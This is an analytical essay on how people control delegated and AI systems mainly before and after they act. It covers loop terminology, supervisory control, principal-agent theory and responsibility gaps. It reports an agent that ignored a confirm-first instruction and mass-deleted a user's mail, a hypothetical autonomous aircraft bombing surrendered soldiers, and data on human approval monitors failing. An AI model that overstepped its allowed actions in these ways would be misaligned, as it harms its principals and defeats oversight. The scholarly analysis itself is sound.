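# Human control before and after the fact: programming and monitoring automated systems that act on their own

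## How control over a delegated task narrows to before and after

A delegated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person deciding each step. Thermostats, autopilots and stock-trading programs are examples, as are AI agents, which plan and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The principal is the person or organisation that hands over the task and on whose behalf the system acts. While the system runs, the principal often cannot follow what it does, let alone steer it. That leaves control beforehand, through design, instructions, limits, testing and the decision to switch it on, and control afterwards, by reviewing what it did and then correcting, stopping or redesigning it. Lawyers and philosophers often call these *ex ante* and *ex post* control.

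People disagree about how accountable this leaves the principal when the system does harm. Some philosophers hold that in certain cases nobody can fairly be held responsible. Others want a person to be able to step in while the system runs, and still others argue that limits set in advance give enough control. Some lawyers would make the duty to pay for harm independent of control.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces how users' control over their tools has shrunk. It starts with the hammer, whose user fully controls it and knows why it works. As tools grew into systems of many parts, users gained efficiency "at the expense of exhaustive control". The owner of a self-driving car hands over even the job of obeying the traffic rules.

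### A mail assistant in three phases

Suppose the head of a research group gives her correspondence to an AI agent. It sorts messages, answers the routine ones, books meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour from collaborators, students, journalists and administrators, and some of the mail is confidential. This example, called the Secretary Agent, comes from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026).

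Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes how its AI model, Claude, can send, answer and forward mail from a Gmail account. By default, Claude asks for approval before each action. In Auto mode, it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, though Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users were divided about the feature when TechRadar covered it in August 2026 in *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*.

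Baum and colleagues split each run of such an agent into specification, action and inspection, or in plainer words before, during and after.

The head of the group has the most control before the run. She picks the product and the folders it may open. She writes its instructions, such as to turn down journalists politely and never forward unpublished work. She chooses which actions need her approval, tests the assistant on old mail, and decides whether to use it at all.

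During the run she can in principle approve, watch or interrupt. In practice she is probably teaching.

Afterwards she reads the sent folder and the log, apologises where she has to, and tightens the instructions or switches the assistant off. Some problems become visible only at this point. Baum and colleagues imagine a week of declined meetings in which every refusal makes sense by itself: the slot was taken, or the topic was peripheral. Together the refusals fall mostly on students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single message would have shown her that. On the other hand, a sent message stays sent, and whatever she learns on Friday can only improve Monday's instructions. (Engineers who study how people supervise automated plants described much the same cycle decades ago, as supervisory control.)

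### In, on and off the loop

Three terms from military debates describe a person's role in the middle phase. Wood (2026), in an article on autonomous weapons, calls a system "in-the-loop" when a human has a direct role in its decisions. An "on-the-loop" system works without human input, but a human can override it at any time. Nobody can guide or override an "off-the-loop" system after deployment. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which examines US rules on weapons, uses nearly the same categories. Its last category is slightly broader than Wood's because it covers robots that select and attack targets without any human input or interaction, and a human may still be able to override a machine that runs without input.

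The head of the group is in the loop if she approves each of the mail assistant's replies. She is on the loop if replies go out by themselves while she watches with a stop button, and off the loop if the assistant runs on an office computer that she cannot reach until evening. By Wood's definition, she still counts as on the loop when she is asleep with her phone beside the bed, though she is unlikely to catch a mistake.

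One person can also keep more control over some actions than others. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes leaving his inbox to several agents. At first he still checked it himself, but a few months later he was content to rely on them to flag what mattered. He still rejects every reply they draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name.

Labels such as "in the loop" describe a person's position relative to a system, which doesn't guarantee control over it. Wood gives the example of an operator who must press a button before a weapon fires. The operator is in the loop, but may understand neither the situation nor the machine well enough to exercise much control by pressing it.

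A civilian case from February 2026 involved a mail agent called OpenClaw. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had told it to confirm with her before acting on her inbox, which nominally kept her in the loop. According to PC Gamer, the agent began rapidly deleting her mail, messages from her phone did not stop it, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the instruction to seek approval was lost when the agent compressed its context, the running text from which the model works. The evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer also noted that the word "stop" alone would apparently have halted the program, but she had tried only variants of it.

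### Why control during the run drops out

Speed is the most obvious reason people can't control a delegated task while it runs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lists stock trading, robot swarms and collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft among the settings where events are too fast or too complex for a human to handle. Email is slower, but a program can still delete a few hundred messages before its owner works out how to stop it.

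Slowness can have the same effect. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter on military systems, treats slow-tempo machines such as long-range undersea surveillance craft as a separate responsibility problem, presumably because nobody keeps watch for weeks over something that rarely acts. It proposes showing people the system's decisions in a simulation, sped up to a human pace. For fast systems such as swarms, it suggests simulated tests whose results help people write guidance for their use. Both proposals have people exercise judgement while preparing to use the system rather than while it runs.

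The volume of messages is a separate problem from their speed. At forty messages an hour, reading each for one minute would take two thirds of the principal's time. People also become less attentive as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of a coding agent's requests for permission to act. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. In an experiment, however, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests.

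Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing human approval with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone guarding real files. The overall rate may therefore understate how well people review real work. The fall within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes did not change. It looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, but these users still seem to have exercised more judgement over the outline of the work than over its steps.

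Sometimes communication with a system fails or was never possible. *Practical Verification* lists deep-sea exploration, space probes and the clean-up of contaminated areas as cases where direct control is infeasible. A radio signal to Mars takes minutes, so whoever sends an order is reacting to a situation that has already changed. Ordinary users run into a milder version of this problem. Yue's phone was connected to her agent, but she couldn't use it to stop the agent.

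The last reason is that approving every step removes the benefit of delegating. When Anthropic introduced the automated check in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it conceded that users who had to approve each step could not start a large task and walk away. Siegler finds even reviewing his agents' drafts tedious. Baum and colleagues argue that real-time review of the mail assistant would be substantive only if the user went back to approving each decision separately.

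This obstacle differs from a radio delay because the head of the research group could approve every message if she wanted to. But she would then be doing her own mail again, with an extra step. She chooses to give up that control to save time, and anyone who later asks her to explain herself can point to that choice.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

When people cannot intervene during a task, control depends more on what the principal and the maker do beforehand. How much they can control in advance depends on the kind of program.

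An old-fashioned mail filter follows rules that somebody wrote by hand. For example, a rule might send reply number three if the sender is on the list of journalists and the subject line contains "interview". The programmer can list every reply the filter might send, and a colleague can check the list. When the filter sends a wrong reply, the programmer can trace it to a line of code. Long lists of rules interact in ways that the programmer misses, but people can still read the rules.

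A learned system has no such list. Its makers choose training examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well. Engineers building a self-driving car, for example, can write the traffic rules into the software as explicit constraints, or they can train one model on recordings of human driving. The trained car stops at a red light because the drivers in the recordings stopped, not because a line of code requires it to. Similarly, the makers of a learned mail assistant can test it on a thousand messages and still be unable to specify what it will do with a new one. Yue's agent had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before she let it into the real one.

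Wood offers a homely case. An ordinary thermostat holds the office at 72°F. A learning thermostat adjusts the room to how warm its owner feels, so on a day when he wears a thick sweater it turns the temperature down, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers for it. The owner set the aim. He never chose that particular response, and the way the device arrived at it is not transparent to him. (Wood counts the device as under its owner's control all the same.)

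Programming a learned system gives people less control than writing rules by hand, because a hand-written rule fixes what will happen, whereas training and instructions only make some responses more likely than others. The model processes an instruction such as "Never forward unpublished manuscripts" along with all its other text. The instruction works only if the model recognizes the attachment as an unpublished manuscript and the instruction is still in the context at that moment. Limits in the surrounding software still fix what the system can do. If the assistant's account has no permission to open the manuscripts folder, the assistant cannot open it, however the model processes the instruction.

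### One wrongly sent message

Suppose the assistant forwards a collaborator's unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, a mishap that Baum and colleagues also consider. People will ask who is responsible, and the question may mean several things.

Accountability is the broadest concept. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the head of the group, and the forum could be the collaborator or the university. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that accountability basically takes place after the event, even if the forum has been watching all along. It therefore depends on what the logs preserve.

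Answerability, the duty to give reasons, comes first. When the collaborator writes to ask why a stranger has the draft, the head of the group owes an explanation of why the assistant could open that file, what she had told it, and how often she checked on it. Owing an explanation does not make her guilty. According to Baum and colleagues, she may offer a justification, which denies that anything wrong happened, perhaps because the recipient was entitled to the draft. Or she may offer an excuse, which admits the wrong but denies that she deserves blame, because she could not reasonably have known that her instruction would fail.

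If she has neither, she can be blamed, which means holding the fault against her with resentment or censure. Blame would be fitting if she had connected the confidential folder in a hurry and never opened the log. Siegler ends his column by jokingly telling the people he has not answered to blame his AI agent. The joke works because readers know that he put the agent in charge.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, with or without fault. If the collaborator loses a patent because of the leak, a court could order somebody to pay even if nobody deserves blame, depending on which rule applies. Some rules impose liability without fault, so Beckers and Teubner (2023) overgeneralize in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* when they write that current law provides no compensation if the humans involved have fulfilled their duties of conduct. Their description does hold for claims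 based on negligence.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers traditionally set two conditions for holding a person responsible. The control condition requires that the person had enough influence over what happened. The knowledge condition, often called the epistemic condition, requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might result. Baum and colleagues trace the "responsibility gap", a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible, to the failure of these two conditions.

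The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener reports in *Internal Research WiP* that many have concluded the driver is not morally responsible, because he could neither foresee nor prevent the accident. Kiener argues that the driver, though not at fault, is still answerable for the death, an idea he develops in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024). If he is right, these two conditions may determine whether blame is fair but not who must answer for the harm.

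The case of the manuscript also raises a difficulty about time. When the assistant sent the manuscript, the head of the group was in a lecture hall. She did not know about the message and could not have stopped it, so she met neither condition at that moment. The week before, she had chosen the assistant, given it access to the folder and written its instructions, knowing that such programs make mistakes. She arguably met both conditions then, since she controlled whether the assistant ran at all and knew the kind of harm it could do, though not that it would cause this particular harm.

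Baum and colleagues think the earlier moment is the one to judge. They argue that sustained delegation means giving up control over the particular message, so a theory that demands such control will always find a gap. They ask instead whether her instructions and checking were adequate to her role. A defender of the traditional conditions can reply that knowing "something may go wrong" is very little knowledge, since the lorry driver also knew that when he started the engine.

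## How different fields describe the pattern

Writers described the research-group head's position long before anyone sold AI agents. Since the 1950s, writers in at least seven fields have observed that people who hand over a task end up controlling it mainly before it starts and after it ends. The delegates they wrote about included learning machines, undersea robots, salespeople and government agencies. They disagree about whether the arrangement is bad, and the management writer Peter Drucker recommended it.

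### Machines that outpace their supervisors

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, its founder, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), attacked the belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build. But he argued that a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and that criticism then comes too late to change anything.

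His main example was a program that played checkers. Its programmer gave it factors to consider, such as pieces won and freedom to move, each with a numerical weight. Between games, the program recalculated the weights from its record of wins and losses. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors and the learning procedure but not the strategy.

Human control can fail for lack of information as well as lack of speed. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had time to shut the factory but didn't know he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. Yue had the reverse problem when she could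 see her agent deleting her mail but could not stop it.

Since nobody can count on interrupting a fast machine, Wiener concluded that people had better be sure they have given it the purpose they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". For example, a machine trained on war games might win on points in a way that destroys the nation. This is good advice, but the checkers program shows that a programmer can get the purpose exactly right and still not know what a learning machine will do to achieve it.

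Engineers reached a similar view by studying people who oversee automated equipment. Thomas Sheridan, who worked on undersea robots at MIT in the 1970s, called their role supervisory control. Baum and colleagues list the five functions he gave the supervisor: planning what the machine should do, teaching it the plan, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the run how to do better next time. With the mail assistant, planning and teaching come before the run, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning afterwards.

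Monitoring is the weak point, because attention fades and constant watching cancels the benefit of delegating. When monitoring fails, intervention usually fails too, because a supervisor can't correct a problem she hasn't noticed. The system could alert her to problems, but then she relies on it to recognise them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, still describes a continuous loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risks, decide and intervene. A supervisor who cannot monitor the system cannot get past the first step.

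Planning, teaching and learning remain, and Baum and colleagues conclude that supervision comes to consist mainly of these functions. But they also become harder. A supervisor who did not watch the run can learn only from what the system recorded. Sheridan's framework also suits physical equipment, where people can usually check whether an action worked. An operator can check whether a robot arm closed a valve, but no instrument can measure whether the assistant should have turned a student away.

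### Employees, contracts and alarms

Drucker, whose best-known book on management appeared in 1954, wrote about managing people. In his model, a manager who delegates a complex task sets goals and limits, stays out of the way while the subordinate works, and judges the results. He called this management by objectives and self-control. The manager can stay out of the way because the subordinate is still exercising judgement during the work.

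Economists use principal-agent theory to describe any arrangement in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and may want something different. Hidden information is a problem before the contract, when an employer cannot tell which applicants are competent and the incompetent ones have good reason not to say so. Hidden action is a problem after the contract, when the employer cannot see how hard the person she hired is working.

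The usual remedy for hidden action is to tie pay to results. Suppose a salesman closes a deal 80% of the time if he works hard and 40% of the time if he idles, and that he dislikes the effort of working hard as much as losing $20. On a fixed wage he does better by idling. If his employer promises a bonus of *b* dollars for each closed deal, he expects 0.8*b* − 20 from working hard and 0.4*b* from idling, so he does better by working hard once the bonus exceeds $50. The employer sets the bonus beforehand and checks the sales afterwards, without having to watch him work.

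Political scientists applied the same reasoning to legislatures, which delegate to government agencies and cannot follow what they do. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the US Congress can monitor agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's activities on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions and complain, then act on the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress, which scholars had accused of neglecting oversight, sensibly preferred fire alarms because other people did much of the work.

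The head of the research group could patrol by reading a random sample of sent messages every Friday, or install an alarm by ending each message with an address where recipients can reach a human. Neither method is dependable. If the assistant sends 2,000 messages in a week and one of them leaks a manuscript, a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of including it. An alarm works only if someone notices the harm and reports it, and a student whose meeting the assistant declined doesn't know that it also declined most of the others.

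### Why software is an odd subordinate

Baum and colleagues keep the economists' account of delegation but drop its assumption that the agent has interests which incentives can align, because a bonus does nothing for a program such as a mail assistant. They replace this assumption with misalignment and drift, meaning that a program may have acquired tendencies that depart from what its principal wants, without pursuing anything for its own benefit. The closest equivalent to a bonus is the measure of success used in training, which the maker sets, not the user.

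Principal-agent theory arguably fits the group head's dealings with the company that sold her the assistant better than her dealings with the assistant, because the company knows more than she does about how the product fails and has its own interests.

Drucker's model has a different problem. A human secretary learns from colleagues why a research group guards its unpublished work, and she applies the reason to cases that nobody mentioned. An employer who suspects a misunderstanding can ask her whether she sees why guarding the work matters, and correct her if she does not. Baum and colleagues argue that these methods do not work reliably with an AI agent, because it has had no professional upbringing, inherits no unspoken knowledge of the office, and may not change its behavior when someone talks to it. They conclude that the principal has to write down beforehand the reasons that a human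 colleague would have absorbed.

They may understate how much current models have learned about professional conduct from the vast amount of text they were trained on. If the head of the group asks a model why confidentiality matters, she will probably get a good answer. A good answer from a secretary is decent evidence of how she will handle the next manuscript, but it is weaker evidence from a model, because the confidentiality instruction may no longer be in the model's context when the manuscript arrives.

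Wiener worried that a delegate might understand its task too well to stay obedient, whereas Baum and colleagues worry that it may understand too little of what its principal cares about. Wiener remarked that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," and recalled the clever Greek slaves who must often have directed their less intelligent Roman masters.

### Officials who no longer decide cases

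Governments have replaced many of their human subordinates with software. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in Dutch agencies, including those handling student grants and traffic fines. At first, caseworkers, or "street-level" officials, dealt with each citizen and had some freedom to judge the case. Later, caseworkers filled in screens, and the software determined the questions and, increasingly, the outcome. In what Bovens and Zouridis called a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases, and the remaining officials design it, manage it or answer questions from the public.

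In such an agency, discretion passes from caseworkers to the people who turn the statute into code. For example, they must decide whether a student who spends half the week at her parents' home counts as living with them. A caseworker would have decided this with the student in the room, whereas a designer decides it once for every student, before any of them applies.

One advantage is that two students in the same position get the same answer, which caseworkers never guaranteed. But nobody is left to notice when the rule fits an unusual case badly, and a student who objects will probably speak to someone who had no part in writing the rule.

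Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, explain why this weakens accountability by treating automation as delegation. In the ideal case, the machine's subtasks all serve the official's goal as she intended, she understands what she has delegated, and she keeps full responsibility for the result. Real offices fall short of this, as in their example of a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with rating software. Her managers press her to use it for everything, she has little time, and nobody has told her that the software does not suit the post she is filling.

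If a rejected applicant asks for reasons, even an honest answer from the employee who used the software will be worthless, because she is wrong about what the software can do. Her managers know more about why she used it, but the applicant has no right to question them. Loi and Spielkamp add that the program need not be opaque for this to happen. Ordinary software causes the same problem when one person answers for a decision that someone else shaped.

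### Behaviour that nobody can predict or explain

The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner puts more weight on opacity. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, Teubner (2019) sets three conditions for the law to treat a program as acting autonomously. The program must choose between alternatives, it must do so by optimising several criteria, and its programmer can neither predict its behaviour nor explain it afterwards, but only correct it after the fact. A learned mail assistant probably meets these conditions, but a mail filter with hand-written rules does not.

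Intelligence and consciousness play no part in the test. Teubner does not even require that the program learn by itself, because victims of harm would then go without compensation whenever a programmer still made the corrections. (He uses the test to argue for a limited legal status that would make businesses liable for their programs' wrongful decisions.)

Wiener thought that a program's principal would eventually understand its behaviour, though perhaps too late to help. The programmer Teubner describes may never understand it, because nobody can explain the program. She can retrain it or add a rule until the behaviour stops, without learning why it started. That may protect other people later, but she still can't tell the person already affected why it happened.

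It is unclear how deep an explanation has to go. Yue could report that her agent had lost her instruction to ask first. That explains why it didn't request approval, but not why the model deleted her mail so readily. A court applying the test would have to decide whether her account was enough. Its decision might also change as better tools for examining models make it possible to explain more of their behaviour. Teubner avoids this difficulty in *Digital Personhood*, an English summary of his argument, by asking only whether a program pursues its own goals and makes decisions that nobody can predict.

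### The middle column in military oversight

Ilse Verdiesen, a Dutch researcher in military ethics, and colleagues developed a framework that presents control over autonomous weapons as a grid. The columns are the periods before, during and after a weapon's use, and the rows are the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern them.

For conventional weapons, the Dutch armed forces have an instrument for every cell:

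- Before use, a United Nations or NATO mandate defines the mission, rules of engagement limit the use of force, and a control setting restricts the weapon itself.
- During use, a targeting process guides the choice of targets, a forward air controller can clear a weapon for release, and some guided missiles correct their own course.
- After use, soldiers assess the damage and file a report that goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. The government also evaluates the mission for parliament.

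With autonomous weapons, there are two gaps in the middle column. The first is that people still set the weapon's goals but it chooses the means, so no operator controls its particular actions. The second is that no independent institution monitors the deployment. This second gap is older than autonomous weapons, because the military runs targeting itself. It becomes more serious when no operator is following events, because reviewers then have no independent way to confirm what happened.

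The grid also shows a break between the last column and the first. The United Nations or NATO writes the mandate, but a national government reviews the mission, so the lessons often don't reach the next mandate. Control after the fact is much less useful if the people who learn from a failure cannot change the instructions. *Losing the Loop*, published by the US National Defense University, describes a related problem in which, as weapons become more autonomous, authority moves earlier, to design and authorisation, and responsibility spreads across everyone who was involved in the system during its life.

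| Field | Control beforehand | While the system runs | Control afterwards | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Choosing the right purpose | The machine outpaces people | Criticism, often too late | The chance to interrupt in time |
| Supervisory control | Planning and teaching | Monitoring and intervening, the first functions to fail | Learning from the run | Sustained attention |
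| Management | Goals and limits | The subordinate's own judgement | Judging results | Little, if the subordinate is competent |
| Economics | Choosing the agent and setting incentives | Hidden action | Results, reports, patrols and alarms | Knowledge of what the agent knows and does |
| Public administration | Turning statutes into code | Software decides routine cases | Complaints and appeals | Judgement in the individual case |
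| Law | Programming | Choices that nobody can predict | Correction without explanation | Reasons for the behaviour |
| Military ethics | Mandates, rules of engagement and weapon settings | No human control of particular actions | Damage assessments, reports and reviews | Independent confirmation of what happened |

These accounts are not wholly independent. Verdiesen's framework draws on research into how governments control European agencies, which treats the relationship as one of principal and agent. Drucker and Wiener, however, started from very different problems, running a company and building a learning machine, and arrived at much the same picture. This suggests that the pattern is a feature of delegation in general. Loi and Spielkamp likewise say that the accountability problems they describe are not necessarily peculiar to AI. But replacing people with software removes what made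 the arrangement acceptable to Drucker, a competent person in the middle whom the manager could question.

### New names for control at the two ends

Until recently, the "loop" phrases used to describe human control included no good term for people who act only before and after a system operates. According to *Let Me Take Over*, the word "loop" may come from control theory, where a system continuously measures and adjusts itself. The engineers Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber found that researchers and officials used the phrases inconsistently. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) illustrated the two familiar ones, "in the loop" and "on the loop", with the Patriot missile system, whose operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

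Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, extended the list to people over, along and under the loop. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, explain that people over the loop have power over a system's goals and constraints, people along the loop do related work in parallel with it, and the system steers the behaviour of people under the loop.

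*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person over the loop as someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, so the term includes control after the fact. This works for very large numbers of decisions, but reviewers learn of harm to individuals late. If the head of the group has her assistant running on the office computer, she is off the loop, in Wood's sense, during the afternoon and over the loop across the week.

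Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by her causal role. A human is in the loop if the system produces no decision without her, and on the loop if the system runs by default but she can redirect it. They divide on-the-loop oversight into three types according to when she acts. In synchronous oversight, she watches the system and can intervene immediately. In asynchronous oversight, she reviews logs and changes how the system will behave in future. In anticipatory oversight, she sets limits and authorisations before the system acts.

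Oversight is synchronous rather than asynchronous when the overseer can act before a decision takes effect, however long that takes. If the mail assistant held its replies until five o'clock and the head of the group reviewed them before they were sent, her review would be synchronous, though slow. A delay like this could also help with the problem Wiener described, of actions too "fast and irrevocable" to interrupt. When the replies can wait, holding them gives her back some of the control she lost to the assistant's speed, though she still has to read them.

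Baum and Laux illustrate anticipatory oversight with a car's emergency brake, which acts too quickly for a driver to correct in the moment. She may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within legal limits. The same driver can have different kinds of control over other functions. For example, the car may ask her to confirm each lane change and let her override the route it picks.

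Every design choice constrains what a machine does later, so Baum and Laux need to explain why adjusting the brake counts as oversight and not just design. They argue that the driver is adjusting a system already in use, for her own circumstances, and can revise the setting after seeing how it works. A factory setting that nobody can revisit is design. They accept that anticipatory oversight acts on the range of possible decisions and never on a particular one. Once the car starts to brake, the driver has no more control than her passenger, and by Wood's definition she is off the loop.

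## The view that nobody can fairly be held responsible

Once the mail assistant is running, the head of the research group has little more say over a particular message than a stranger does. Some philosophers conclude that it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the message's effects, and that for some harms it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. Much of the later debate starts from his paper, which the philosopher John Danaher described as "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times' *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (2023).

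### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, which gives the user control over it and makes her responsible for the results, as long as the machine works as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. The same holds for candles, which need no manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

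Matthias thinks that machines that learn break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Neither of them can control what it does in that situation.
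4. Nobody else is responsible, and the machine itself cannot be.
5. So there are harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

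A human supervisor would not solve the problem. Matthias describes a program that detects lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. A pathologist could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a place with a pathologist available to do that would not need the program.

Matthias accepts that harm can already occur without anyone being responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a rover through a Martian sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay, and the rover falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, and he thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic.

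### From coder to creator

Matthias supports his claims about prediction and control with an account of how programming changed. It starts with hand-written code, where any error is the programmer's. The builder of an expert system instead writes facts and rules, such as those for diagnosing engine faults, and the software searches through them in an order she may not know. She can still inspect the rules, but a neural network, like the learned mail assistant, has none.

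Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, reduces the maker's control further because the program can keep learning while in use. It learns partly by making errors, so its maker has to permit them. In genetic programming, random variation and selection write the program, so machine-made code comes between the maker and her product. Finally, software agents and mobile robots act where their maker cannot see them, so she may not hear about a fault until much later. Matthias writes that the programmer has by then gone from coder to "creator of software organisms", and that much of her former control has passed to the people and situations the machine learns from.

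This history only partly fits the mail assistant. The language model inside such an assistant usually keeps the same weights while in use, so its maker can run the identical model on thousands of test messages before selling it. Nobody could do that with a lift that relearns how to operate every week. The maker still cannot test the assistant on every message it will receive, but this unpredictability comes more from the mail than from learning during use.

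### Programmer, commander, machine

Matthias (2004) mostly assumes that the machine cannot be responsible. A later chapter, *From coder to creator*, proposes five criteria for holding such machines responsible in a purely legal sense. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues the point by considering each candidate for responsibility. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. No malfunction or confused order caused the attack, and the aircraft had reasons for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

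The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they didn't predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a more promising candidate for responsibility. Officers are responsible for artillery shells that land off target, because they accept that risk when they give the order to fire. Sparrow allows that the same reasoning may cover a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thinks that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for its choices.

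The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if punishing them does, and punishment requires that they suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if people could feel sympathy for the robot, or feel that they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a human soldier's, so sending it to war to spare human soldiers would defeat the purpose.

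Sparrow concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong. He argues that war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the killing, and that if no one can, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves.

The comparison may work against Sparrow. Most people would blame an adult who armed a child and sent him into a village, even though the adult did not pick the victims. Sparrow could answer that they blame the adult for arming the child, not for each killing. Much of the debate is about this distinction between responsibility for taking a risk and responsibility for the harm that follows.

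Considering the candidates one at a time may also be a mistake. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people.

### A leak that nobody foresaw

Suppose everyone involved with the mail assistant has been careful. The group's head told it never to discuss unpublished work, blocked its access to the manuscripts folder, tested it on old mail and reads its log every Friday. The maker also tested it thoroughly. One afternoon the assistant tells a journalist that the group can comment on an enzyme in June. An hour later, it tells a conference organiser that a collaborator would prefer to speak after June. Neither message reveals anything confidential by itself, but the two recipients share a flat, and together they work out that the collaborator has an unpublished result. The journalist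 asks a rival laboratory for comment, and the rival rushes its own work into print first.

Someone might say that even this was foreseeable, since people do piece secrets together from scraps of information. For the sake of argument, we can assume it wasn't.

On Matthias's account, neither the head of the group nor the maker knew about the leak or controlled it, so the collaborator has simply been unlucky, like the owners of the rover. Sparrow's argument gives a less certain result. If the assistant is merely unpredictable, the head of the group resembles the artillery officer, who accepted the risk and remains responsible. She escapes responsibility only if the assistant chooses its own ends, in some stronger sense that Sparrow admits he cannot fully explain.

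The leak could have happened without machine learning. A careful human secretary could have sent the same two messages, and few people would have blamed her or her employer.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of four problems:

- **Culpability gap:** Nobody deserves blame for a harm. For example, an automated car crashes after its driver, its manufacturer, several software suppliers and a regulator have all influenced its behaviour, and none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash.
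- **Moral accountability gap:** People cannot explain their own conduct to each other. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software cannot tell her patient why it found a disease.
- **Public accountability gap:** Citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. Private contractors were unable or unwilling to explain failures in software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.
- **Active responsibility gap:** The people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The manager of a technology company sincerely believes that protecting her customers' privacy is not her job.

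These gaps can also arise without a machine that learns. In a large bureaucracy, so many people can each contribute a little to a harm that nobody is clearly to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

The head of the group may face a moral accountability gap as well as a culpability gap if the log does not show why the assistant mentioned June. But when there is an active responsibility gap, the victims often have someone to blame, because a manager who ignores a duty she ought to have noticed is usually at fault.

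### Critics of the argument

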